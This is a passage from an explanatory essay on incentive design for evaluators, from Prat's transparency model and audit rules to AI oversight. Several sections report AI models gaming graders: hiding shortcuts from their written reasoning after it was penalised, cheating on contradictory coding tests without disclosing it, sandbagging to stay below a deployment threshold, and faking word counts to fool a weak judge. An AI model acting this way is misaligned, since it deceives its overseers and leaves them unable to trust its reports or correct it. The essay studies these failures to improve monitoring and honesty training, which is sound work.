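An evaluator can also discourage gaming through what it publishes. Saeedi and Shourideh extend their rating model to an agent who can put effort into productive work or window dressing, which raises the indicator without creating value. For example, a company seeking a good environmental rating can reduce its pollution or write a more flattering report. Suppose again that three equally likely results are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the audience, and that the two kinds of effort change their probabilities in different ways.

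| Effect of effort on the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 | Publish everything | Pool the bottom two | Pool the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive work: −0.1, −0.1, +0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Window dressing: −0.2, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Under full disclosure, the agent has equally strong incentives for productive work and window dressing. Pooling the bottom two results, so that poor and middling results get the same rating, halves the incentive for window dressing and leaves the incentive for productive work unchanged. In this example, window dressing mainly raises the scores of poor results, and pooling removes much of that gain. Productive work mainly creates excellent results, which still earn the full reward. Pooling the top two results would have the opposite effect.

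With a single kind of effort, pooling could strengthen incentives only if some better results were weaker evidence of work. In the table, a better result is never weaker evidence of either kind of effort. Full disclosure is still not the best policy, because some results are stronger evidence of productive work and others of window dressing.

Saeedi and Shourideh prove that the best rating pools either the worst results or the best ones if higher results are steadily more, or steadily less, informative about productive work relative to window dressing. For a broad class of distributions, they also show which end to pool. When window dressing raises the average result more easily than productive work does, the evaluator should pool the worst results if window dressing mainly lifts the general level, and the best results if it mainly widens the spread. When productive work raises the average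 more easily, the evaluator should do the opposite.

Sometimes no rating can discourage window dressing without also discouraging productive work. If both changed the probabilities in the same proportions, any pooling would weaken both incentives equally, and the evaluator would need a different indicator.

### Testing someone over a probation

Employers and regulators can often keep testing until they are sure. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer who has a new worker on probation and wants to keep him only if he is suitable. A suitable worker always performs well, and an unsuitable one can imitate him but finds it tiring. At any moment the employer can hire the worker permanently, fire him, or continue testing, which is costly.

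The employer hires after a pass, an achievement that only good performance can produce, and fires after a failure, a lapse that only poor performance can produce. More intensive testing makes passes and failures arrive faster, but it also gives an unsuitable worker more reason to imitate a suitable one. If he does, the employer learns nothing from the test. The employer therefore has to keep the test weak enough that the unsuitable worker doesn't choose to imitate.

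Suppose being hired is worth 1 to the worker, being fired is worth −1, and imitation costs him 0.2 a month. Let V be the value he currently expects from the probation. A pass would gain him 1 − V and a failure would lose him V + 1, so he won't imitate as long as

pass rate × (1 − V) + fail rate × (V + 1) ≤ 0.2.

If an unsuitable worker's prospects are poor (V = −0.6), the employer can look for failures at a rate of up to 0.5 a month, but for passes at a rate of only up to 0.125. If his prospects are good (V = 0.6), these limits are reversed. The employer can therefore look hard for failures when the worker expects to lose the job anyway, and for passes when he expects to keep it.

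Cetemen and Dilmé find that the employer usually looks for only one kind of evidence at a time. If imitation takes a lot of effort and probation is cheap, it looks for failures while it has a low opinion of the worker and for passes while it has a high one. When it looks for failures and finds none, its opinion of the worker rises, an unsuitable worker has more to lose, and the employer has to test less intensively. Its opinion settles at an intermediate level, where it waits for conclusive evidence and never hires anyone just because he has not failed. Everyone who enters probation therefore eventually gets the right decision, though it may take a long time.

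An employer who could commit in advance would keep the test equally intensive throughout the probation. If the test looked only for failures, this employer would keep testing and refuse to hire even when almost certain that the worker was suitable. An employer who couldn't commit would hire the worker at that point. Unsuitable workers would foresee this and have more reason to imitate good performance until then.

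An employer who looks for passes recognises suitable workers sooner but keeps unsuitable ones on probation longer, and one who looks for failures does the reverse. If unsuitable workers can easily imitate suitable ones and probation is expensive, any test weak enough to be informative takes too long to be worth running, so the employer hires or fires immediately based on existing beliefs.

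## Should the evaluator watch the work or only its result?

Most of the evaluators so far have judged agents by their results, but many could also watch the work itself. An investor could look at every trade a fund manager makes, and an AI developer can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Holmstrom's informativeness principle suggests that they should, since extra information about effort never makes a contract worse. But *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that watching can backfire when an expert cares about her reputation and the evaluator wants her to use her own judgement.

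Prat distinguishes information about an action's consequences from information about the action itself. Investors learn about consequences from a fund's yearly return and about actions from a list of its trades. In his model, seeing the consequences helps the evaluator, but seeing the action can lead experts to ignore what they know.

### Experts who ignore their own evidence

Suppose an expert has to choose between A, buying a company's shares, and B, staying out. Each is equally likely to be right. Half of all experts are able and half are weak, but no expert knows which she is. She studies the company privately and finds evidence for one option. An able expert's evidence always points to A when A is right, but is equally likely to point to either option when B is right. A weak expert's evidence is equally likely to point to either option in both cases.

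The evidence is correct 5/8 of the time on average, so an employer wants experts to follow it. It points able experts to A three-quarters of the time and weak experts only half the time. If experts follow their evidence and the employer sees only their choices, she puts the chance that an expert is able at 3/5 after A and 1/3 after B, so an expert whose evidence points to B would rather choose A. Everyone then chooses A, which is right half the time, and the employer learns nothing about who is able.

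Now suppose the employer sees only whether the choice proved right. The employer puts the chance that the expert is able at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. (Prat prints 2/5 for a failure, but the error does not affect his argument.) The expert can improve her reputation only by being right, so she follows her evidence. Her choice is right 5/8 of the time, and the employer learns something about her ability.

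The problem remains even if the employer sees both the choice and the result. The table gives the employer's estimate of the chance that an expert is able, assuming experts follow their evidence.

| | A proves right | B proves right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chose A | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Expert chose B | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing A never looks worse than choosing B, and it looks much better if A turns out to be right. An expert whose evidence points to B knows that B is twice as likely as A to be right. She still expects a reputation of 5/9 from choosing A and only 1/3 from choosing B, so she chooses A.

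In the earlier models where hiding information increased effort, the evaluator usually learned less about ability as a result. In Prat's model, an employer who cannot see the expert's choice gets better decisions and also learns more about ability. Prat assumes that experts do not know their own ability. In another version, where they have some idea of it, they are less inclined to conform, but his main results still hold.

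### When watching helps

Experts conform in this example because choosing A signals much higher ability than choosing B. Suppose instead that able experts also recognise B 80% of the time. If the employer sees both choices and results, an expert whose evidence points to B now expects a reputation of 0.44 from choosing B and 0.39 from choosing A, so she follows her evidence. With these numbers, experts switch from conforming to following their evidence when able experts recognise B 75% of the time.

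Seeing the choice then helps the employer judge ability. An expert who wrongly chose B is certainly weak, while one who wrongly chose A still has a 29% chance of being able. An employer who saw only that both had failed would give each a 17% chance of being able. Prat proves that the employer should see the action if and only if experts would still follow their evidence, rather than ignore it to make the choice that suggests more ability.

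Watching also works better when results are known quickly. If the employer always sees the choice in the 80% example, experts follow their evidence only if she has at least a 66% chance of also seeing the result before she judges them, because otherwise choosing A is too safe. Prat gives the example of a health reform, whose provisions are public immediately but whose effects may take years to appear. He argues that governments should not reveal such decisions before people can observe the consequences, and notes that Sweden gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

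He also cites a study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, who found that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds. Pension fund managers explain their strategies directly to professional investors, while mutual fund investors typically look only at yearly returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways that affect their returns.

An employer may find it hard to commit to not looking at an expert's choices. Once an expert has made an informed choice, seeing it can only help the employer judge who is able. Prat shows that the employer would gain most from looking in exactly the cases where it should have committed not to.

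### When an explanation weakens a threat

An evaluator can also know too much about why an agent failed. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) shows that easier access to information about performance can make threats less credible and so weaken incentives.

For example, suppose an employer threatens to dismiss any worker whose project fails. Half of the workers are able, and able workers succeed more often, but no worker knows his own ability. Working lowers a worker's payoff by 0.3 and raises his chance of success by 0.4, whatever his ability. Losing the job would lower his payoff by 1. He works because doing so reduces his expected loss from dismissal by 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 he gives up. The threat is credible because workers who fail are less able, on average, than the people the employer could hire to replace them.

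Now suppose the employer can easily investigate each failure. If she finds that the worker is able and was probably unlucky, she would rather keep him. Effort now protects a worker's job only if he turns out to be weak. That saves him 0.2 on average, which is too little to make up for the effort, so he stops trying. The employer loses fewer able workers but gets less effort from everyone. If effort is valuable enough, she would be better off in a more distant relationship, where she couldn't find out why projects failed.

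A later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009), shows that reducing the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

### Why read a model's reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can score the answer, the reasoning or both. In Prat's terms, testing the answer gives information about consequences, and reading the reasoning gives imperfect information about the action.

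The main argument for watching the work is that a score can reward shortcuts that pass the grader's checks without doing the task. Suppose a model has to write a program, and the grader runs a set of tests on it. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while a program that only recognises the tests passes 90% of the time. If the grader rewards every pass, training favours the shortcut, and the developer sees only a rising score.

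A model's reasoning may reveal what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends checking the reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, alongside other safety methods, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, finds that a weak model monitors a stronger one better, and gains more from extra computing time, when it can read the stronger model's reasoning. Asking the stronger model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the replies, improves monitoring further.

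A developer who discovers shortcuts this way may want to punish them. Suppose the developer gives a score of zero whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest attempts still score 0.6 on average, but shortcuts that the model does not mention score 0.9. The penalty therefore gives the model a reason to hide its shortcuts rather than stop taking them.

### A penalty that fell on the reasoning

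Google saw the effect of such a penalty by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of the training of any model that Google released.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

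Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention about 11. By the end there would be 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and did not mention about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have become about four times as common, while a developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. A careful reader could still have caught many of the shortcuts, because the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of them even at the end.

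In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than ordinary training, caused the model to stop mentioning them. But it comes from one small run, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models or with other penalties.

### How far a model resembles Prat's expert

Prat's expert and the model in Google's run both adapted to what the evaluator could see, which made what the evaluator saw less informative. The quality of the checks on results also matters in both cases. Prat's expert conforms less when failures become known. In the programming example, an unmentioned shortcut earns less than the 0.6 for an honest attempt if a separate check of the finished program catches more than a third of shortcuts and scores them zero.

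However, Prat's expert changes her decision, whereas the model kept taking shortcuts and mentioned fewer of them, which is closer to misreporting than to conformism. A model would be more like the expert if it abandoned an unusual but correct method because the grader preferred conventional-looking reasoning.

Judging only results is also riskier for AI developers than for the employer Prat describes. That employer can ignore the expert's choice and still reward good decisions because the expert cannot fake a success, whereas an AI model can pass a test without doing the task. The employer can also see exactly what the expert chose, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns.

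The expert conforms because she foresees how her choice will affect her reputation. A model doesn't need this foresight, because training makes whatever earned a high score more likely, including reasoning that happens to leave out a shortcut. But a developer can base the model's score only on results, whereas Prat's employer cannot write a contract that rewards success and ignores the expert's choice.

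### Reading without rewarding or punishing

This control allows a compromise in which the developer reads the model's reasoning but never lets it affect the score. The model then gains nothing in training by hiding a shortcut, and the developer can still look for one. Google cites the accidental penalty as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Prat describes a similar idea from Canice Prendergast, who studied workers who slant their reports towards what they think the boss already believes. If pay does not depend on the report, they become fully honest but put in as little effort as possible. A developer can avoid this drop in effort by continuing to reward results, and could also reward honest reports separately.

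Leaving the reasoning out of the score may also rule out some safety methods that use process supervision, which scores the steps a model takes as well as its final answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this may improve safety but may require training on the written reasoning. The Forum accepts that future research could favour process supervision even if it makes the reasoning a less reliable guide for monitors.

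The compromise also requires developers not to choose between models by how clean their reasoning looks. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model. One takes shortcuts in 10% of tasks and always mentions them. The other takes them in 12% of tasks and mentions half, so shortcuts show up in its reasoning in only 6% of tasks. Releasing the version with the cleaner reasoning would mean releasing the one that cheats more, even though training never penalized the reasoning. The developer would do better to use the reasoning to find out how the tests can be fooled and then fix them, because the shortcut would then stop earning a reward whether or not the model mentioned it.

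Even if a developer does all this, the reasoning may become less informative for other reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, uses the word "monitorability" for how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. In May 2026, UK AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked but relied on properties, such as reasoning in text, that future systems might not have.

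By December, UK AISI's pre-release tests of models indicated that several of these properties were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report behind that account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

Developers may not notice such changes in time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, was better at controlling its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

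## When does it pay an agent to report truthfully?

An evaluator often has to rely on what the agent tells it. A benefits office reads applicants' statements about their savings, and a developer may ask a model whether it took a shortcut. The evaluator can check some of these reports or design the reward so that a true report earns a higher reward than a false one.

### How often to check

Suppose a lie gains the agent g if nobody detects it. If the evaluator does detect it, the agent loses the gain and pays a fine F. With a detection chance of p, lying is worth (1 − p)g − pF on average, while honesty is worth 0. Honesty therefore pays when

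p ≥ g / (g + F).

If g is 10 and F is 40, the evaluator has to catch 20% of lies. With a fine of 90, it would have to catch only 10%, and with no fine, it would have to catch every lie. If an audit detects a lie only half the time, the evaluator has to audit 40% of reports to catch 20% of lies.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies this inequality to AI agents that must justify a proposed action, and adds the cost of writing the justification. If a convincing lie costs k more to produce than the truth, the required chance of detection falls to (g − k)/(g + F). (The paper prints k with the opposite sign, but its payoffs imply this version.) With k = 5, catching 10% of lies is enough, so an evaluator that asks for hard-to-fake evidence can halve its audits.

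Audits also make mistakes. Suppose an audit catches every liar it examines but also wrongly accuses one honest agent in ten. Honesty is then less attractive because honest agents also risk the fine, so the audit rate needed to deter lying rises from 20% to about 22%. At that rate, about 2% of honest agents pay a fine they do not owe, and auditing more often would only increase that share. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proves a similar result for a firm that screens applicants. The firm's decisions are most accurate when audits are just frequent enough to deter cheating, and if audits become much more frequent, qualified people stop applying.

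A heavier fine allows fewer audits and therefore fewer false accusations, but each false accusation does more harm. The paper finds that the firm and a planner who cares about everyone agree on how much deterrence they need but disagree on the mix of fines and audits. Because the firm pays for audits but wrongly accused applicants bear the harm from heavy fines, the firm has reason to prefer heavier fines and fewer audits.

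### Whom to check

The best audit rate also depends on what the agent claims. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an office that pays different amounts for different claims. Suppose that the office pays 1, 2 or 3, that a third of applicants are entitled to each amount, and that a detected lie costs the applicant 5, including the payment.

People entitled to 1 stay honest only if no lie is worth more than 1 on average. The office must therefore audit claims of 3 at a rate of (3 − 1)/5, or 40%, and claims of 2 at 20%. Claims of 1 need no audits, because nobody gains by lying to get the smallest payment. Overall, the office audits 20% of applicants, whereas it would have to audit 40% if it used the same rate for every claim.

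The general rule is

audit rate = (payment − u) / penalty,

where u is what the best lie is worth, and the office ignores claims that pay less than u. It can save on audits by tolerating some lies. With u = 2, it audits only claims of 3, at a rate of 20%, and people entitled to 1 will lie. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of an audit and the harm from a false claim. Das and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can get as close as the office likes to the best possible result. Provided that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments, the office gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before it sets the rates.

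At exactly the rates in the example, some applicants do equally well by lying and by telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that these applicants do whatever is worst for the office, so the office should audit slightly more. In their own example with two payments, auditing exactly a quarter of the larger claims may leave the office with a value of 0.25, while auditing slightly more makes everyone honest and raises the value to almost 1.875.

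An office with too few auditors may be unable to deter any lying. In the example with three payments, suppose it can audit fewer than 20% of applicants. If everyone claims 3, a false claim is worth more than 2 on average because so few are audited, and nobody entitled to less than 3 has a reason to be honest. The office then does best to spend its whole audit budget on claims of 3.

Concentrating audits on the largest claims discourages exaggeration but can encourage people to leave things out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers language models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the chance of an audit rises with how much a model reports, the model can avoid audits by reporting nothing. In a simulation of 600 cases that scored reports with a standard rule, reporting no factors was the best response in 39.7%. When the chance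 of an audit did not depend on the report, truthful reporting was always best. A minimum audit chance of 10% for every report was enough to make truthful reporting best in 98.4% of cases.

Real language models followed these incentives almost every time when the researchers listed the payoff from each report. They reported truthfully much less often when they had to work out the best report from a description of the audit rule.

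### Paying for accurate probabilities

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not lied if it stays dry, so an audit of that one forecast cannot catch her out. But an evaluator can pay her according to a proper scoring rule, under which she expects the best score by reporting exactly what she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score,

loss = (r − y)²,

where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

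Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she says 100%, her expected loss is 0.30, because she loses 1 whenever it stays dry. In general, someone with belief q expects a loss of

q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The first part comes from her uncertainty about the event, which no report can reduce. The second is what she loses by misreporting, which is zero only if r equals q.

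Other reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration. If her loss were the distance between her report r and the outcome y, she would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting her true belief of 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%.

### When the report decides who is chosen

The Brier score barely penalizes a small exaggeration. Saying 75% instead of 70% adds only 0.0025 to the expected loss, which may be small compared with what the agent could gain if the report also decides who gets a job or a grant. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems where several language models work on a task and a coordinator uses only the most confident contributions.

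Suppose being chosen is worth b to an agent whose honest report would miss the cutoff by d. If the Brier score has a weight of η in its payoff, exaggerating pays when

b > ηd².

With b = 0.1 and η = 1, an agent can profitably exaggerate by up to 0.32. Raising the weight η to 10 reduces this to 0.1. No finite weight completely removes the incentive to exaggerate, because an agent close enough to the cutoff can get chosen by telling a tiny lie.

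The coordinator can instead subtract b from the payoff of every agent it chooses, so that being chosen brings no net benefit and only the score matters. Zhou and colleagues take this compensated score from earlier work by Craig Boutilier and add a penalty for displacing others. Suppose there is room for one contribution, a rival reports a 75% chance of being right, and an agent that believes its own chance is 70% exaggerates just enough to win. Under their audited mechanism, the agent gains an average of 0.70 in credit for being right but loses 0.75 for displacing the rival. This net loss of 0.05 is added to the 0.0025 it loses from the score, so a small miscalculation is less likely to make lying look profitable.

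The table shows how often agents below the cutoff reported enough confidence to cross it.

| | Selection only | Brier score added | Compensated score | Audited mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reports calculated for 50 artificial cases near the cutoff | 100% | 28% | – | 0% |
| Language models on their own | 95.8% | 51.6% | – | – |
| Language models with a payoff calculator | – | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |

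The top row shows the incentives, because an optimiser chose those reports. In the other two rows, six language models competed for two places on each of 200 web-search tasks. The Brier score reduced exaggeration, but much remained. Models with the calculator exaggerated more under that score, perhaps because they could see their rivals' reports and exactly how much they would gain by lying. The more elaborate mechanism did worse than the compensated score in one respect, as it led to the same selection as honest reports on 85.5% of tasks, compared with 92.5%.

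The coordinator can check only 30% of contributions, chosen at random regardless of what the agents reported, and divide the resulting scores by 0.3. This leaves the average incentive unchanged, but payoffs vary more as checks become rarer. With a 10% audit rate, their variance was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking, and more than half of the rounds had no check.

Both remedies also require the coordinator to know how much the agent values being chosen. In simulations, a 5% error in this value lowered the share of correct selections from 100% to 46.5% under the audited mechanism and to about 15% under the compensated score. An employer who asks candidates how confident they are will rarely know that precisely how much each one values the job.

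### Passing a test without knowing anything

An evaluator may also want to know whether a forecaster knows anything. A common test is calibration. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster knows the pattern and correctly forecasts 0% or 100% each day, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score separates them, with average losses of 0 and 0.25, although a poor score can also mean that the events were hard to predict.

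In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even how often it rains, can pass the calibration test whatever the weather does by choosing forecasts partly at random. One way is to find two neighbouring forecasts, such as 60% and 61%, where it has so far rained more than 60% of the time after the lower one and less than 61% of the time after the higher one. The forecaster then picks between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected errors almost cancel, whether or not it rains.

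Penalties are not enough to keep uninformed experts from posing as informed ones. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, describe a contract that pays an expert for a theory but imposes a larger penalty if the theory fails a test. An informed expert would sign, but so would an uninformed one who knew how to pass. Uninformed experts can pass many standard tests, including all those based only on the forecasts the expert actually made and the outcomes that followed.

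Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test without this weakness. The expert must submit a complete theory in advance, giving probabilities for what follows every possible history, including histories that never occur. A correct theory passes with probability one, and however an uninformed expert randomises, he is certain to fail on some sequences of events. But those sequences may never occur, and if he can narrow the possibilities to any finite list of random processes, he can still pass with near certainty.

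### When nobody knows the truth

Scoring rules need an outcome to compare with the report, and there may never be one for something like the quality of an essay. Peer prediction instead scores each report by how well it predicts someone else's report. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser showed in 2005 that this can make honesty an equilibrium, provided everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the reports are related.

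Suppose half of all essays are good, and each grader's impression is right 80% of the time. A grader who thinks an essay is good should expect a 68% chance that a colleague agrees (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The mechanism treats a report of "good" as a 68% forecast that the colleague will also report "good", and a report of "bad" as a 32% forecast, then applies the Brier score. If the colleague is honest, a grader who liked the essay expects a loss of 0.22 from reporting "good" and 0.35 from reporting "bad".

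If graders' impressions were unrelated, both reports would imply the same forecast, and a grader would gain nothing by being honest. *Theorist Toolbox* describes an AI-assisted research method that proposed a peer-prediction scheme for eliciting honest grades. The scheme had a similar flaw, and the method's own reviewing step rejected it.

Graders can also agree without reading anything. If they all say "good", each loses only 0.10, so this equilibrium has a higher payoff than honest reporting. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) cites an experiment in which people did coordinate on uninformative reports, and another in which students graded quizzes more accurately when a peer-prediction scheme determined their extra credit.

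Burrell and Schoenebeck tested schemes meant to encourage honest reports on simulated and real peer grading. They point out that a student who deserves a B will not be satisfied with an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F, so the rewards should reflect the quality of each student's work and not just encourage honesty on average. Most of the schemes did poorly by this standard, and those that did best were highly vulnerable to strategic reports. Adding a statistical model of the graders sometimes made the rewards reflect quality better and reduced the vulnerability to strategic reports.

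*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when the supervisor is weaker than the models. The method scores a model by how much its answer helps another model predict the remaining models' answers, and the paper reports that it resists deception. However, models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and a score based on their agreement could reward those mistakes too.

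### Rewarding a confession

AI models often mention a problem in their reasoning but leave it out of their reports. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution could not pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated, but three others cheated in 65% to 86% of attempts. Those three recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every change had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. The notice stated no penalty for the models to weigh against the benefit of passing.

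OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward models for disclosing misbehavior. After the model answers, the developer asks it to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

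Suppose an agent earns a reward R if the judge accepts its confession. The judge accepts an honest confession with probability q and a false one with probability s, so the agent earns qR on average by being honest and sR by lying. The agent therefore earns more by being honest when q exceeds s, even if the judge is easy to fool.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has passed a programming test by a trick. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, the model does better to confess honestly as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

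They expect q to be higher than s because a guilty model can usually show what it did. The judge then has to check only the fault the model pointed out, which is much easier than searching the whole answer. A good cover story also takes more work than the truth, like the costly lie in the audit inequality. The argument is strongest for blatant cheating, which leaves the clearest evidence.

Honesty becomes harder to sustain if the developer punishes what the model admits. If an admission costs L, an honest confession earns qR − L, and honesty pays only when

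(q − s)R ≥ L.

With q = 0.9, s = 0.5 and R = 1, an agent does better by reporting truthfully as long as it loses no more than 0.4 by doing so. If the developer took back a task reward of 1, lying would earn the agent more unless R rose to at least 2.5. In Google's accidental training run, mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning brought a penalty and no reward, and the model came to leave more of its shortcuts out. OpenAI keeps the loss from honesty, L, at zero during training. A developer can still use a confession to repair a faulty test, as long as the model keeps the reward it has already earned.

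The same condition must hold for a model that did nothing wrong. If the judge accepted invented faults more readily than a truthful claim of good behaviour, training would teach the model to make false confessions.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts and other misbehaviour. Averaged across the tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, and 7% if it had misbehaved in 60%.

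Most failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model answered without written reasoning, so they could be useful if future models reason less in text.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at spotting wrong answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

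The inequality predicts this result when an honest admission is easy to check. Even a judge that counts badly can confirm a wrong count once the model has pointed to the sentence. However, OpenAI did not repeat this experiment without the confession training, so we can't tell how honest the model would have been anyway.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state which instruction it had broken, instead of saying it was unsure.

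The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which the model had a reason to answer badly because it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer confessions counted as full admissions. Barak and colleagues found that most of the failures were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

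A judge can check whether an answer is wrong but may be unable to check why the model gave it. In that case q and s are almost equal for a statement about motive, and the reward gives the model little reason to be honest about it. A developer most needs to know the motive here, because it separates a model that can't do the task from one that is hiding its ability.

Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. When Barak and colleagues gave confessions to the monitors in OpenAI's monitorability tests, the monitors often did worse, and sometimes better, than when they read the model's reasoning. Many of those tests check whether a hint influenced the model's answer. Being influenced by a hint doesn't breach instructions, so the model doesn't have to report it in a confession.

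### More honest or more thorough?

These results do not establish that the training made the model more honest. OpenAI chose tests that would lead the model to misbehave, but not tests that would lead it to lie about its misbehaviour afterwards. The team also found no deliberate omissions even in the confessions from before the training. If the model was not lying to begin with, the improvement probably came from more careful and complete confessions. That is still useful to a developer, but it is weak evidence of how a model with something to hide would behave.

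The weak-judge experiment comes closer, because the model did learn to deceive the judge in its answers. But a model that learns to trick a grader may still admit to the trick when asked. A stronger test would start with a model that lies in its confessions and check whether the training stops it, including on subjects the training did not cover.

Related work suggests that training in honesty can carry over to new situations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models also admitted to hidden objectives. It also cites research at Anthropic, which found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversation can improve its reports about itself. So a special channel for confessions may not be essential.

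*Split Personality Training* proposes a different kind of separation, which puts an honest persona in a small set of added weights. The developer switches these weights off while the model works and switches them on to review what it did, so training the persona cannot change the main model's behaviour. Confession training, by contrast, changes the same weights that the model uses for its normal answers, so it could affect how well the model does its main task.

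*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares a trained observer with a model trained for honesty and prompted to answer through a channel reserved for honest statements. The observer averaged 0.907 and the honesty-trained model 0.884 on how reliably they ranked bad behaviour above good, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The honesty-trained model did better than the observer at detecting flattery and responses to pressure to cause harm, but worse at detecting reward hacking, the kind of cheating for which OpenAI's confessions had looked most promising. The gap is small, and the honesty training used examples written by a different model, so better training data might close it.

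## Do AI models respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

The confession inequality compares the reward a model gets for admitting a shortcut with the reward it gets for hiding one. An employee could make that comparison before deciding what to do, but a language model in training may never make it, because rewards can change its behavior without the model anticipating them.

### What a reward does in training

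A contract motivates an agent who knows the terms, values the payment and chooses accordingly. Reinforcement learning (RL), the kind of training that uses a grader, requires none of this. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model receives no payment and doesn't need to know the scoring rule.

The mathematics is familiar all the same. In the basic version of RL, the average adjustment to each weight is proportional to

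Cov(reward, derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight).

The rule for updating a model in training has the same form as the condition for effort under a contract, a = Cov(reward, evidence of effort). Under the contract, the agent works out how the reward depends on effort and chooses its effort accordingly. In training, the procedure instead estimates the covariance from a sample of answers and adjusts the model. Incentive theory can therefore predict which way training will push a model, even one with no foresight.

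It is a poorer guide to how fast the model will change. Take again the model that has to write a program, where an honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. An agent who understood the tests and cared only about passing would switch to the shortcut at once. Training can reinforce the shortcut only when the model happens to try it. If the model takes it in a share p of attempts, the push towards it is proportional to

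p(1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.6).

The push toward the shortcut is 0.027 if the model takes it one time in ten, 0.0003 if it takes it one time in a thousand, and zero if it never tries it.

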